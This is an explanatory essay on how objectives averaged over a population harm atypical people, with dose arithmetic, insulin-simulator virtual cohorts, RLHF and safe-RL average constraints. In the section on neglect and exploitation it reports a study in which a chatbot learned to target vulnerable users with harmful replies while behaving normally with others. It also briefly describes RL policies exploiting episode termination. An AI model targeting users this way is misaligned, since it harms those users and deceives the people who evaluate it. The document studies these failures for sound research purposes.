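# Objectives that serve the average case but harm the tails of a heterogeneous population

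## What does it mean to serve the average and harm the tails?

Many automated systems make one kind of decision for many people. An insulin controller, the software in an automated insulin pump, sets doses for people with diabetes who respond differently to the same amount of insulin. A chatbot answers users who want different things from the same question. Developers usually train and judge such a system by how well it does on average over the people it will serve. The average can be good even when results are bad for people who are unlike the typical patient or user, and sometimes changes that raise the average make those people's results worse.

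A model can have a low average loss but a high loss for some small group. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) named this pattern representation disparity in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. Their opening example was speech recognition, where systems with high overall accuracy still make systematically more errors on minority accents. Language models raise the same concern because their developers pool text from many sources and then combine many people's judgments into one objective. In *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) warn that aggregate success can coexist with poor performance for rare users.

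### The usual objective

A policy is the learned rule that chooses an action, such as a dose or a reply, from what the system has observed. Engineers also call it a controller when it regulates a body or a machine. The objective is the quantity that training maximizes or minimizes. A person's context is the set of fixed traits that determine how that person responds, and the system often cannot observe these traits. The population is the distribution from which people, and therefore their contexts, are drawn.

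Cancer treatment is one example. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, train a policy that decides each month whether a man with advanced prostate cancer should take the drug abiraterone or pause it. His context is the starting mix of drug-sensitive and drug-resistant cells in his tumor, and the rates at which those cells grow and compete. Nobody observes these directly, so the policy must choose based only on the history of a blood marker and its own past decisions.

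Write *c* for a context, *D* for the population and *π* for a policy. Each month *t* brings some reward *r*, and the expected return for one person is the sum of those rewards, averaged over everything random that might happen to that person:

$$J(\pi; c) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t \;\middle|\; \pi, c\right]$$

Training then looks for the policy with the highest average of this quantity over people:

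$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim D}\left[J(\pi; c)\right]$$

There are two averages, an inner one over chance and an outer one over people. In practice nobody knows *D*, so developers replace the outer average with the mean over a sample. The sample may consist of real patients, with traits estimated from clinical records, or of virtual patients, each a set of parameters that makes a physiological model behave like one person.

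Xie and colleagues call the population average "the natural goal" for a policy that will treat a new patient without first learning about him. This seems reasonable, because if all anyone knows about the next patient is that he comes from *D*, his expected return is exactly this average. But the average doesn't show how the policy treats patients who differ from most of *D*, because it combines their returns with everyone else's.

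Chatbot training has the same structure. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to score well on a reward learned from people's judgments of its replies. These people differ in ways the training data usually don't record. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) treats those differences as hidden context and points out that a model tuned to average preferences may give some subgroups of users worse replies than it could.

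A single policy can treat people differently. An insulin controller that doses more when glucose is high gives different doses to different people, and to the same person at different hours. Bi and colleagues separate this from the harder case, in which two people show the system the same readings but would do best with different actions. A single policy has to give both the same action, so at least one of them won't get the one that is best for them.

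### The dose example

The smallest version of the harder case has one decision and two kinds of patient. Suppose 90% of patients need 10 units of a drug and 10% need 4. The controller cannot tell them apart, so it gives everyone the same dose *d*, and each patient's loss is the squared distance between that dose and the dose they need. The average loss is

$$L(d) = 0.9\,(d-10)^2 + 0.1\,(d-4)^2$$

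Setting the derivative to zero gives 1.8(*d* − 10) + 0.2(*d* − 4) = 0, so *d* = 9.4, which is the average need. Typical patients get 0.6 units too few and have a loss of 0.36 each. Atypical patients get 5.4 units too many, so their total dose is more than twice what they need, and they have a loss of 29.16 each, 81 times that of typical patients. The average loss is 3.24, although no individual patient has that loss.

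For any atypical share *e*, the best single dose is 10 − 6*e*. At that dose, the loss is 36*e*² for a typical patient, 36(1 − *e*)² for an atypical patient, and 36*e*(1 − *e*) on average.

| Atypical share | Best single dose | Loss per typical patient | Loss per atypical patient | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.00 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 25% | 8.50 | 2.25 | 20.25 | 6.75 |
| 10% | 9.40 | 0.36 | 29.16 | 3.24 |
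| 5% | 9.70 | 0.09 | 32.49 | 1.71 |
| 1% | 9.94 | 0.004 | 35.28 | 0.36 |

With an even split, the best dose is halfway between the two groups' ideal doses, and both kinds of patient lose the same amount. As the atypical share falls, the average loss approaches zero, while each atypical patient's loss rises toward 36, the loss they would suffer if the developers had left them out altogether. A smaller atypical group means fewer people to harm, and the total loss does fall. But a developer who compared these five populations by average loss alone, and assumed that a lower average was better for every patient, would be wrong about the atypical patients in every row after the first.

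The example is deliberately crude. Squared error treats an overdose and an underdose of the same size as equally bad, but an insulin overdose is worse because it can push blood sugar dangerously low within hours. The example also leaves out learning, whereas a real controller can adjust the next dose after measuring how the patient responds to the first.

### Four things people call the tail

Researchers use "tail" for the bad end of a distribution, but they do not always mean the same distribution. The word has at least four meanings, and a remedy for the problem in one sense can do nothing for it in another.

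One is bad luck. Suppose every patient's need in the dose example swings by 3 units from day to day, up or down with equal chance. The best single dose is still 9.4. A typical patient's loss is now 5.76 on a good day and 12.96 on a bad one, while an atypical patient's is 5.76 or 70.56. Half of the worst tenth of all patient-days are atypical patients' bad days, and the other half belong to typical patients who were merely unlucky. None are atypical patients' good days. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) criticizes methods that confuse bad luck with high expected loss. These methods guard against high observed loss, which may be random noise, when the aim was to help people with high expected loss. If bad luck itself is the concern, a risk-sensitive objective such as CVaR (conditional value at risk) is appropriate. CVaR is the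 average loss over the worst fraction of cases, and here each case is an outcome.

A different tail consists of the people with the worst expected outcomes under the policy, found by averaging out each person's luck before ranking them. In the dose example these are the atypical patients. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) defines the tail this way for systems that must serve many tasks or clients, and notes that poor results for 10% of clients may deter new ones however good the average is. This tail matters most to anyone who uses a system every day, because luck evens out over time but a poor fit persists. CVaR can address it if the cases are people instead of outcomes, and a controller that adapts to each person addresses the cause, which is the use of a single rule for people who differ.

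In a third sense, a tail is a subgroup, a set of people with shared traits such as an age band or a first language. Its members may or may not be the people with poor expected outcomes. If atypical patients make up a tenth of the men and a tenth of the women, each sex has an average loss of 3.24, and comparing the sexes reveals no problem. The relevant label may also be missing from the data. Duchi and colleagues give the example of US lenders, who by law may ask applicants about race only to show compliance with anti-discrimination rules. Worst-group optimization trains a system to minimize the loss of whichever listed group does worst, so it suits cases where someone can list the groups. If nobody can, a suitable alternative is a subgroup audit, which searches a finished system for groups with much worse results.

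The last tail consists of people whom a policy makes worse off than they would be under some baseline. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) count a person as harmed when the chosen action gives a strictly worse outcome than the baseline action would have, and the harm rate is the share of people harmed. Two groups with the same average effect can have very different harm rates. In *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026) recount a much-debated example by Mueller and Pearl in which a treatment lowers the death rate by 28 percentage points among both women and men. Among women, the treatment saves 28% and kills no one, while among men it saves 49% and kills 21% who would have lived without it.

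The full distribution of outcomes does not show how many people a policy harms either. Kallus (2022) explains in *Treatment Effect Risk* that the worst-off tenth under a new policy may be different people from the worst-off tenth under the old one, so the bottom of the distribution can rise while many individuals lose. No one can observe the same person both with and without the treatment, so researchers have to estimate or bound the harm rate. Limiting that rate is meant to protect the tail made up of people who lose from the treatment.

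### Worse than others, worse than one could, worse than before

A patient who says a system treats him badly may be comparing his treatment with other patients', with what a better system could give him, or with what he had before. These complaints often occur together, which leads to mistaken arguments about remedies.

Suppose a clinic has been giving everyone 10 units and switches to 9.4. The atypical patients' loss drops from 36 to 29.16, though they remain far worse off than the other patients and than they would be on their own dose. The typical patients' loss rises from 0 to 0.36, though they remain the best-served people in the clinic. The average loss improves from 3.60 to 3.24, and the harm rate is 90%. If the clinic had instead been giving everyone 7 units, at a loss of 9 each, the same switch would help the typical patients and more than triple the atypical patients' loss, for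 a harm rate of 10%. The new policy and the patients are the same in both cases, and only the baseline differs. As Scauda and colleagues write, "harm is inherently relative," so a harm rate has no definite meaning unless its baseline is stated.

Comparison with others has a different weakness, because the gap between groups can close without anyone gaining. Suppose the clinic can tell its patients apart, leaves the atypical ones on 9.4 units and cuts the typical ones to 4.6. Everyone now loses 29.16, so the gap is zero. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down and argue that many methods for enforcing equality between groups produce it in milder forms, by making results worse for the better-off group without helping the worse-off one. They prefer a minimum standard that every group must reach. Their objection seems right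 for medicine, where a correct dose benefits a patient whatever other people get. Gaps can still be useful evidence, since a large one is often the first sign that a system was built around the better-off group.

Showing that a group does worse than it could requires an estimate of the best it could do. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, work with medical data in which some patients have had more tests than others. Fewer tests mean less information, so a group's loss may be high even under the best model of the kind in use. The paper therefore measures excess loss, which is a group's loss minus the lowest loss achievable for that group.

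Ranking the groups by raw loss instead of excess loss can reverse their order. If typical patients' needs swing by 7 units a day and atypical patients' by 3, and everyone receives a dose of 9.4, typical patients have the higher expected loss, 49.36 against 38.16. But 49 of the typical patients' loss and 9 of the atypical patients' loss come from the swings, which no fixed dose can remove. The excess losses are again 0.36 and 29.16. Someone who raised the dose to 10 to help the group with the higher raw loss would harm the atypical patients, whose dose was already too high.

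How well a group could do also depends on which alternatives are available. No single dose brings both groups to zero, but separate doses do. Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, set two conditions for systems that assign a separate model to each group. "Rationality" compares each group's results with a baseline, requiring the group to do at least as well as it would under one model trained on everybody. "Envy-freeness" compares them with an available alternative, requiring that no group would do better with another group's model. A group can meet both conditions and still have the worst results. Both conditions also concern group averages, and Cai and colleagues note that their definition does not require every individual to prefer the model assigned to them.

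## Why does optimizing an average leave atypical people behind?

### When there is no conflict

Maximizing an average doesn't have to sacrifice anyone. Suppose the controller in the dose example can observe each patient's type, and can set one dose for typical patients, *d*ₜ, and another for atypical ones, *d*ₐ. The average loss becomes

$$L = 0.9\,(d_t-10)^2 + 0.1\,(d_a-4)^2$$

Each dose appears in only one term, so changing it doesn't affect the other term. The minimum is at 10 and 4 units, where everyone's loss is zero. The weights 0.9 and 0.1 don't affect the answer, and neither would 0.999 and 0.001.

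The same holds for any number of contexts. If *p*(*c*) is the share of people with context *c*, and π_c is the part of the policy that applies to them, then

$$\max_{\pi}\sum_c p(c)\,J(\pi; c) \;=\; \sum_c p(c)\,\max_{\pi_c} J(\pi_c; c)$$

The two sides are equal if the policy observes *c* and can be any function of it. Developers also need enough data to find the best π_c for every type, and a reward that measures what is good for each person. When all four conditions hold, a policy that gives some type less than its best cannot have the highest average, because developers could improve it for that type without making it worse for the others.

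*Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer et al., 2022) proves a version of this for controllers. A policy that is optimal in every context is guaranteed to exist only if the policy can take the context into account. Otherwise, either one policy happens to be best in every context, or there is at least one "conflict state", where the best action differs between contexts.

*Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) shows that, in prediction, every group reaches its own minimum error, whatever its weight, if the input features reveal the group or if the group adds no information once the features are known. The second condition holds, for example, when a blood test measures a patient's need directly, so the patient's type no longer matters. The proof assumes unlimited data, an unrestricted model and trustworthy labels. Groups may still have unequal error, because one group's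 minimum may be higher than another's.

### Hidden contexts

Most systems have partial information about the people they serve. Suppose a test correctly identifies 90% of atypical patients and 90% of typical ones. The patients it flags as atypical include 9% of the population who are atypical and another 9% who are typical. A flagged patient is equally likely to be either type, so the best dose for flagged patients is 7 units, while the best dose for the rest is 9.93 units.

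The test lowers the average loss from 3.24 to 1.98, and the atypical patients' average loss from 29.16 to 11.6. But the atypical patients whom the test misses now have a loss of 35.1 each, up from 29.16, because a negative result moves their dose closer to 10. Typical patients with a false positive go from a loss of 0.36 to 9. So information that helps a group on average can still leave some of its members worse off.

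How well a compromise works depends on what the actions are. A dose between 4 and 10 units is at least partly right for both types. In *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) study machines in which the same motor command has opposite effects in two contexts. If one context requires a push to the left and the other a push to the right, the average is no push, which suits neither. They contrast this with changes in mass or gravity, where a single policy can do well in every context. When contexts need incompatible actions, any policy that is not given the context and has no memory must fall well short of the best in at least one of them.

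Sometimes any compromise between groups lowers the average. In an example from Benjamins and colleagues, an action earns a reward of 10 in one context and 1 in another. Suppose a second action does the reverse, and 90% of people are in the first context. Always taking the first action earns 9.1 on average, and any mixture of the two earns less. People in the minority then get 1 instead of the 10 they would get from the second action, and they would still get 1 if the majority were only 51%.

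A policy with memory can do better because it can gradually infer a person's context from their responses. But it must make its first decision without any history, and learning what to do after every possible history takes a lot of data. In Xie and colleagues' most general guarantee, the number of patients that must be sampled grows exponentially with the number of decisions, although they avoid this when similar patients have similar returns.

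### Limited capacity

Context doesn't help if the rule is too simple to use it. Suppose 80% of patients need 10 units, 15% need 7 and 5% need 4. The controller receives every patient's type but can store only two doses, so two of the types have to share a dose. The lowest average loss comes from giving the largest group its own dose of 10 and the other two a shared dose of 6.25. The largest group then loses nothing, while patients who need 7 lose 0.56 each and those who need 4 lose 5.06 each. The shared dose is closer to 7 because three times as many patients need 7 as need 4.

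The limit can also be legal. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, observe that lawyers commonly read the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act as barring lenders from using different predictive models for different groups. A lender with one model must decide how much weight to give each group's errors. Fallah and colleagues call 0.9 the natural weight for a group that makes up 90% of the population, though a planner who wanted to protect the smaller group could choose 0.5.

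With squared error, each group influences the result in proportion to its share of the population, but other losses can be harsher on minorities. If the loss in the dose example were the absolute difference between the dose given and the dose needed, the best single dose would be the median need, which is 10. Atypical patients would have no influence on the dose until they made up half the population.

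### Small groups and missing ones

Next, suppose the clinic can give each type its own dose but has to estimate those doses from data. Individual needs scatter around 10 and 4 with a standard deviation of 3, and the clinic has records for 900 typical patients and 100 atypical ones. The standard error of an estimated mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size, so it is about 0.1 units for typical patients and 0.3 for atypical ones. Since loss is squared error, these errors add 0.01 to each typical patient's expected loss and 0.09 to each atypical patient's.

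Weighted by their shares, the two types each contribute 0.009 to the average, which is 0.018. With 750 typical and 250 atypical records, the average would fall to 0.0144. So even a developer who cared only about the average should collect more data on the rare type than its share of the population would require. The best allocation is different when everyone must share one model. Fallah and colleagues find that it should then favor groups with more weight in the objective, but move toward equal numbers if the groups differ greatly and the distribution of their traits is also unknown.

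Estimation errors in a shared model can also help one group and harm another. If the clinic gives everyone 9.5 units when the best single dose is 9.4, the typical patients' loss falls by 0.11 and the atypical patients' loss rises by 1.09, but the average loss rises by only 0.01. The average changes little near its minimum, so errors like this are hard to detect from it.

Separate models remove the trade-off between groups, but *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) points out that they can't use data from related groups to make up for a small sample. Suppose atypical patients needed 9 units instead of 4. The best common dose would be 9.9, which would add 0.81 to each atypical patient's loss beyond the unavoidable loss from individual variation. A separate dose estimated from *n* atypical patients would add 9/*n*, so it would beat the common dose only with 12 or more of them. With the original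 difference of 6 units between the groups, one patient is enough.

If a type of person is missing from the training population, that type has zero weight in the objective, so nothing the policy does to them changes it. Reweighting doesn't help, because any multiple of zero is zero. The robust training method that Hashimoto and colleagues propose has the same limit, because it can only reweight people already in the data. Xie and colleagues' guarantees likewise hold only if the training population is broad enough to include the patients of interest.

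Training data can miss a rare type of person by chance. A type that makes up 1% of the population is absent from 37% of random samples of 100 people. People missing from the data can also suffer a loss greater than the 36 in the dose example, because a rule that sets the dose from a measured trait could extrapolate to a much worse dose for someone whose trait lies outside the training data.

### A reward that is wrong for a few

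So far the reward has been correct for everyone, but in practice developers often train on a proxy, something easier to measure than a person's welfare. Suppose the clinic scores each dose by how patients say they feel an hour later. Typical patients report feeling best at 10 units, which is the dose they need. Atypical patients report feeling best at 16 units, but they need only 4, and the excess harms them later.

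A controller that cannot distinguish the types will choose 10.6, the average of 10 and 16 weighted by each type's share. The atypical patients' true loss is then 43.56, higher than if the developers had left them out of the data. More records of the same kind would only make the estimate of 10.6 more certain, and the average score would look good because the proxy is right for nine patients in ten.

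### Safety limits set on an average

An obvious safeguard is to limit how much danger a policy may cause. In the standard formulation, which Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) set out in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, training maximizes expected reward subject to a cap on expected cost:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \text{cost}_t\right] \le \text{limit}$$

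A cap on a population average has the same flaw as a reward averaged over the population. Suppose patients may spend, on average, at most 1% of their time with dangerously low blood sugar. If 90% of them spend 0.5% and the other 10% spend 5.5%, the average is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%, and the policy meets the limit exactly. Most patients are then in danger for about 7 minutes a day, and the rest for 79 minutes. If everyone else were never in danger, a group making up 10% of patients could be in danger 10% of the time, and a group making up 1% could be in danger all the time.

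Training can push a policy toward such an outcome. A common method applies the same penalty to every unit of average danger, so it reduces danger first where doing so sacrifices the least reward. If protecting atypical patients would mean underdosing everyone else, protecting them sacrifices more reward than protecting typical patients.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem "safety compensation" in language models. They score each reply with a cost, and a cost above zero means the reply is unsafe. In their example, the replies to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5, so the average is safe although the second reply is not. They also trained a model whose average cost was already below the limit while nearly half its replies were unsafe, and found that enforcing the average limit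 did not make it any safer. They propose counting only the costs above zero, so that very safe replies cannot offset unsafe ones. Applied to the diabetes limit, this means counting only each patient's time above 1%. The average excess is then 0.45 percentage points, so the limit is not met.

### The attrition loop

The calculations above hold the population fixed, but people who get poor service may leave. Hashimoto and colleagues model what happens when developers keep retraining on whoever remains. In each round the system serves its current users, some of each group leave, new users arrive, and the developers fit the next model to the new mix. For group *k*, with *n* users, average loss *L* and *b* arrivals per round,

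$$n_k^{\text{next}} = n_k\,\nu(L_k) + b_k$$

where *ν* is the fraction who stay, which falls as loss rises.

Suppose a clinic has 900 typical and 100 atypical patients, and gains 90 new typical patients and 10 new atypical ones each month. The fraction of patients who stay each month is e^(−*L*/9), where *L* is their loss. At the usual dose of 9.4, 96% of typical patients stay and 4% of atypical ones do. After a month the clinic has about 955 typical patients and 14 atypical ones, so the atypical share has dropped from 10% to 1.4%. The best dose for this new population is 9.91, which raises each atypical patient's loss from 29.16 to 35. Someone who tracked only the clinic's average loss would see it fall from 3.24 to 0.51, mostly because the worst-served patients left.

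Even a balanced population can tip over. Suppose the clinic has equal numbers of each type, equal arrivals, and a common dose of 7, so that everyone loses 9. Chance then gives it slightly more typical patients. The dose rises a little, which makes typical patients likelier to stay and atypical ones likelier to leave. Each round multiplies the original imbalance by

$$\nu(9) + 18\,|\nu'(9)|$$

The first term is the part of the imbalance that remains because people stay. The second is the part added by the changed dose, which depends on *ν*′, a measure of how sharply departures respond to loss. The imbalance keeps growing if the sum exceeds 1, that is, if the response to the changed dose is larger than ordinary turnover, 1 − *ν*(9).

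With the staying rule above, the two quantities are 0.74 and 0.63, so the imbalance grows by about 10% a month. This example rescales one from Hashimoto and colleagues' paper, in which one group is served perfectly at every other resting point. At those points, almost all the favored patients stay and accumulate, while the other group shrinks to little more than each month's arrivals.

Quicker departures don't always make things worse. If the fraction who stay were e^(−*L*/6), the two quantities would be 0.67 and 0.78, and small imbalances would die out because equal numbers of new arrivals from each group would replace most of the clinic every month. If the loss is plain distance, though, no staying rule makes the balance stable, because the dose jumps to whatever the larger group needs as soon as one group is larger.

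*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019) gives a more general condition. Suppose that as one group's share of users grows, decisions get better for that group and worse for the other, and that users leave when decisions get worse for them. Then a group whose share starts to fall will keep losing share. The result covers systems that start nearly empty and grow. The researchers also find that a fairness rule can fail to stop the decline if it equalizes something other than what makes people leave. Giving everyone the same dose is one such rule. A dose of 7 would equalize the loss and keep both types in proportion to their arrivals.

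The loop can operate even if people don't quit. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes users who get less relevant recommendations and so engage less, which leaves the system with less data about them.

Leaving can also help people if they have a better alternative. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) analyzes populations that choose among several providers, each of which retrains on the users it attracts. Under broad assumptions, the stable outcomes include local minima of the total loss. A patient whose only clinic gives 9.4 units has no alternative. But if one clinic gave 9.3 units and another 9.5, atypical patients would prefer the first and typical patients the second, and retraining would move the doses toward 4 and 10.

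### Neglect and exploitation

A minority can do badly through neglect, when the system makes no allowance for it, or through exploitation, when the system identifies its members and treats them in a way that harms them. Neither term implies intent. Exploitation requires a reward that is wrong for some people and a policy that can recognize them.

The dose example can produce both. The last two rows of the table use the rating an hour after the dose as the reward. For atypical patients, this rating peaks at 16 units.

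| Reward for atypical patients | Does the controller know the type? | Dose for typical patients | Dose for atypical patients | True loss per atypical patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No | 9.4 | 9.4 | 29.16 |
| Correct | Yes | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong | No | 10.6 | 10.6 | 43.56 |
| Wrong | Yes | 10 | 16 | 144 |

Giving the controller each patient's type removes the harm if the reward is correct but more than triples it if the reward is wrong, while typical patients still get exactly what they need. This follows from the same algebra that made the no-conflict case safe. A policy that can treat each type separately maximizes the recorded reward for each type, whether or not that reward is good for those patients.

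Being rare does not protect atypical patients. If they made up 1% of the population, a controller that could identify them would still give them 16 units, if it had enough data to learn this. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports the same pattern in a chatbot that learned to target the 2% of simulated users who rewarded harmful replies, while behaving normally with nearly everyone else.

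Neglect and exploitation therefore call for different responses. More data on the minority and a more flexible model can both reduce neglect, but they make exploitation more precise. Comparing groups by recorded reward can reveal neglect but may miss exploitation, because an exploited group's scores may be excellent. If a clinic couldn't fix its rating system, hiding patients' types from the controller would reduce the harm, lowering the loss from 144 to 43.56. Hiding types is harder with a chatbot, which can infer the relevant traits from what users write.

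## What happens to atypical patients when controllers are trained on virtual ones?

Researchers can study this problem unusually directly in insulin control, because they train and test controllers on simulated patients. They can run the same patient through the same week under two controllers and see whether the new one makes that patient worse off. But the quality of this evidence depends on how well the simulated population represents real patients, and developers have to choose whom to include.

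### How developers build a virtual population

Much of this work uses the UVA/Padova simulator, which researchers at the University of Virginia and the University of Padova built for type 1 diabetes, a disease in which the body cannot make insulin. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014) set out its workings in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*. It is a system of differential equations that track glucose from the stomach into the blood and tissues, and insulin from under the skin into the liver and blood. One of them gives the rate at which tissue takes up glucose under the influence of insulin:

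$$U = \frac{(V_{m0} + V_{mx} X)\,G_t}{K_{m0} + G_t}$$

Here *G*ₜ is the glucose in the tissue and *X* is the delayed action of insulin, and both change from minute to minute. The other three symbols are constants that differ between people. For example, a given dose of insulin has little effect on someone with a low *V*ₘₓ. The full list of constants that defines a virtual patient is called a parameter vector.

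To make a population, the developers draw each virtual patient's set of parameters at random from a joint distribution, which describes how much each parameter varies and which ones tend to vary together. The first version of the simulator, finished in 2008, had 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. That year the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted it as a substitute for preclinical animal trials of certain insulin treatments, including closed-loop controllers, which set doses automatically from a glucose sensor. By 2014, 32 academic research groups had used the simulator.

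The makers of the virtual cohort built it to span the variation seen in real patients. They argued that a model of the average patient would be of little use for designing an artificial pancreas, because a controller has to work on particular people. On this view, a virtual population protects atypical patients, since a controller that works only on typical bodies will fail in simulation before it reaches a clinic. As evidence that the cohort captures real variation, Dalla Man and colleagues report that the amount of carbohydrate a unit of insulin covers and the amount a unit lowers glucose, which doctors use to set doses, have similar distributions in virtual and real patients.

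The argument is good, but it holds only if the virtual population includes atypical patients and developers check how each of them fares.

### Who is missing from the population

The variation in the 2008 population came from people without diabetes. According to Dalla Man and colleagues, reliable joint distributions were then available only for nondiabetic adults. Visentin (2016) reports in *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments* that the model was based on 204 healthy people. The developers kept the spread of these people's parameters but changed the averages, assuming that people with type 1 diabetes produce more glucose at rest, that children are more sensitive to insulin than adults, and that adolescents are less sensitive.

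The averages therefore reflected diabetes and age, while the spread around them was that of healthy adults. If people with diabetes differ from one another more than healthy adults do, a population built this way will have too few extreme patients even if every average is right.

The 2013 revision corrected several faults. Insulin becomes more effective as glucose falls below a person's normal level. The first version left this out, so it understated how low glucose could go. The developers added this effect by multiplying *X* in the equation above by a factor that grows as glucose drops. They also added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose when it is low. The glucagon response weakens over years of diabetes, so each virtual patient now had a duration of illness as well as an age. The developers also lowered the average resting glucose from 140 to 120 mg/dL to match what they had seen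 in recent trials.

The revision also introduced checks on who could enter the population, because random draws sometimes produced implausible bodies. One check uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a parameter vector *x* lies from the average vector *μ*, given the covariance matrix Σ that records how the parameters vary together:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

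The developers discard any draw whose distance is above the 95th percentile. This removes impossible patients, but it also removes possible ones who are rare, because the distance doesn't distinguish between them. If the atypical patients in the dose example made up 5% of the population, the average need would be 9.7 units and they would be the 5% farthest from it, so the check would remove all of them and nobody else. In the simulator, parameters vary continuously instead of forming two distinct types, so the check removes patients at the edges of the population.

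Another check discards any adult or adolescent for whom one unit of insulin covers more than 30 grams of carbohydrate. The average for virtual adults is 15.9 grams. If an adult needed 4 units for a meal that requires 10 for the average adult, one unit would cover about 40 grams, so that adult would fail this check too.

Some patients are missing because the model cannot describe them. The 2008 and 2013 versions hold each person's parameters fixed through the day. The review *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains that a given meal therefore produces the same glucose curve at breakfast as at dinner, and that only the 2017 version added variation within the day. A patient whose response to insulin differs widely between morning and evening has no counterpart in the earlier versions. Developers of learned controllers routinely simulate a week or more,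 although Dalla Man and colleagues warn that the FDA accepted those earlier versions for single meals only, and that simulating several meals in a row with fixed parameters would not be realistic.

### How virtual patients compare with real ones

The simulator's validation studies were small. Resalat, El Youssef and colleagues (2019) review them in *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system*. In the main test of the 2013 version, researchers took 24 glucose records from each of two clinical studies. They gave the real patients' insulin doses to all 100 virtual adults, picked the virtual adults whose results were closest, and compared them with the real patients. The 2013 version matched better than its predecessor overall, but it significantly overestimated time spent with low glucose. This kind of test can show that a real patient has a near match among the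 100 virtual adults, but not whether unusual patients are as common in the simulator as in life.

Years after the FDA's decision, Visentin, Dalla Man and Cobelli (2016) noted in *One-Day Bayesian Cloning of Type 1 Diabetes Subjects* that nobody had yet fitted the model to data from people with type 1 diabetes. Resalat and colleagues report that when researchers did fit it to data from 47 people, the estimated insulin sensitivity was about 30% below the simulator's standard values.

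Resalat and colleagues also built a rival virtual population and tested it against real patients, which allows a direct comparison of spread. They matched 20 adults who had worn an artificial pancreas for three and a half days to virtual patients by weight and daily insulin, then ran the same controller on the virtual patients with the same meals. Time in range, the share of time glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL, averaged 78.1% for the virtual patients and 74.3% for the real ones. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that the two groups performed similarly.

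The averages were close, but the standard deviation was 5.1 points among virtual patients and 8.1 among real ones. In a second trial, where the device also delivered glucagon, the figures were 5.5 and 10.9. A standard F test for unequal spread gives a p-value of about 0.05 for the first pair and below 0.01 for the second. This difference in spread mainly affects the tails. If time in range followed a normal distribution with the first trial's figures, about 1 in 26 real patients would spend less than 60% of the time in range, compared with about 1 in 5,000 virtual patients. Twenty people are too few to estimate such rates precisely, but a developer who relied on these virtual patients would probably underestimate how many real ones do badly.

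One likely reason is that Resalat and colleagues varied only body weight and the few parameters that matter most, chiefly insulin sensitivity, while real people differ in many other ways. *Validation of the UVA Simulation Replay Methodology Using Clinical Data* (2024) similarly criticizes simulators in general for often reproducing only a limited range of behavior and glucose conditions. The replay method it tests starts instead from data real people recorded in daily life.

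### One training recipe for thirty bodies

A learned controller can fail an atypical patient even when that patient is in the virtual population and has a policy trained for them. Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) reported such a case in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*. The paper was an early demonstration that a neural network could learn to dose insulin without information about meals. They trained a separate policy for each of 30 virtual patients from an open-source version of the UVA/Padova simulator. Each policy chose a dose every five minutes based on the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses.

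In the best-known result, median risk was 8.34 under an idealized form of manual dosing and 4.24 under a version of the learned controller that received meal information. The risk scale combines the dangers of high and low glucose. Without meal information, the learned controller had a median risk of 6.50, compared with 8.86 for a conventional controller of the kind that commercial pumps use. It still did better than the conventional controller for nearly every patient.

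The only exception was a simulated patient labeled adolescent#002. The policy that Fox and colleagues trained from scratch for this patient reliably gave no insulin, and the patient's glucose was above 180 mg/dL 97% of the time.

The cause lies in the reward. At each step the policy lost points according to a risk function of the glucose level *b*:

$$\text{risk}(b) = 10\,\left[3.5506\left(\ln(b)^{0.8353} - 3.7932\right)\right]^2$$

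(The formula printed in the paper has a misplaced bracket and a mistyped constant. This version gives the values that Fox and colleagues report, a risk of 25 at both 70 and 280 mg/dL.) Risk is zero at about 139 mg/dL and rises faster below that level than above it. It is 84 at 40 mg/dL and 56 at 400, so 99 below the ideal is worse than 261 above it. This makes medical sense because high glucose does most of its damage over years rather than hours.

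When the reward is never positive, a policy can limit its losses by quickly driving the patient's glucose to an extreme, which ends the simulation. Fox and colleagues discouraged this with a penalty of 100,000 points whenever glucose fell below 10 or rose above 1,000 mg/dL. On a subset of six patients, the penalty cut the rate of catastrophic failures, in which glucose drops below 5 mg/dL, from 4.2% to 0.2%.

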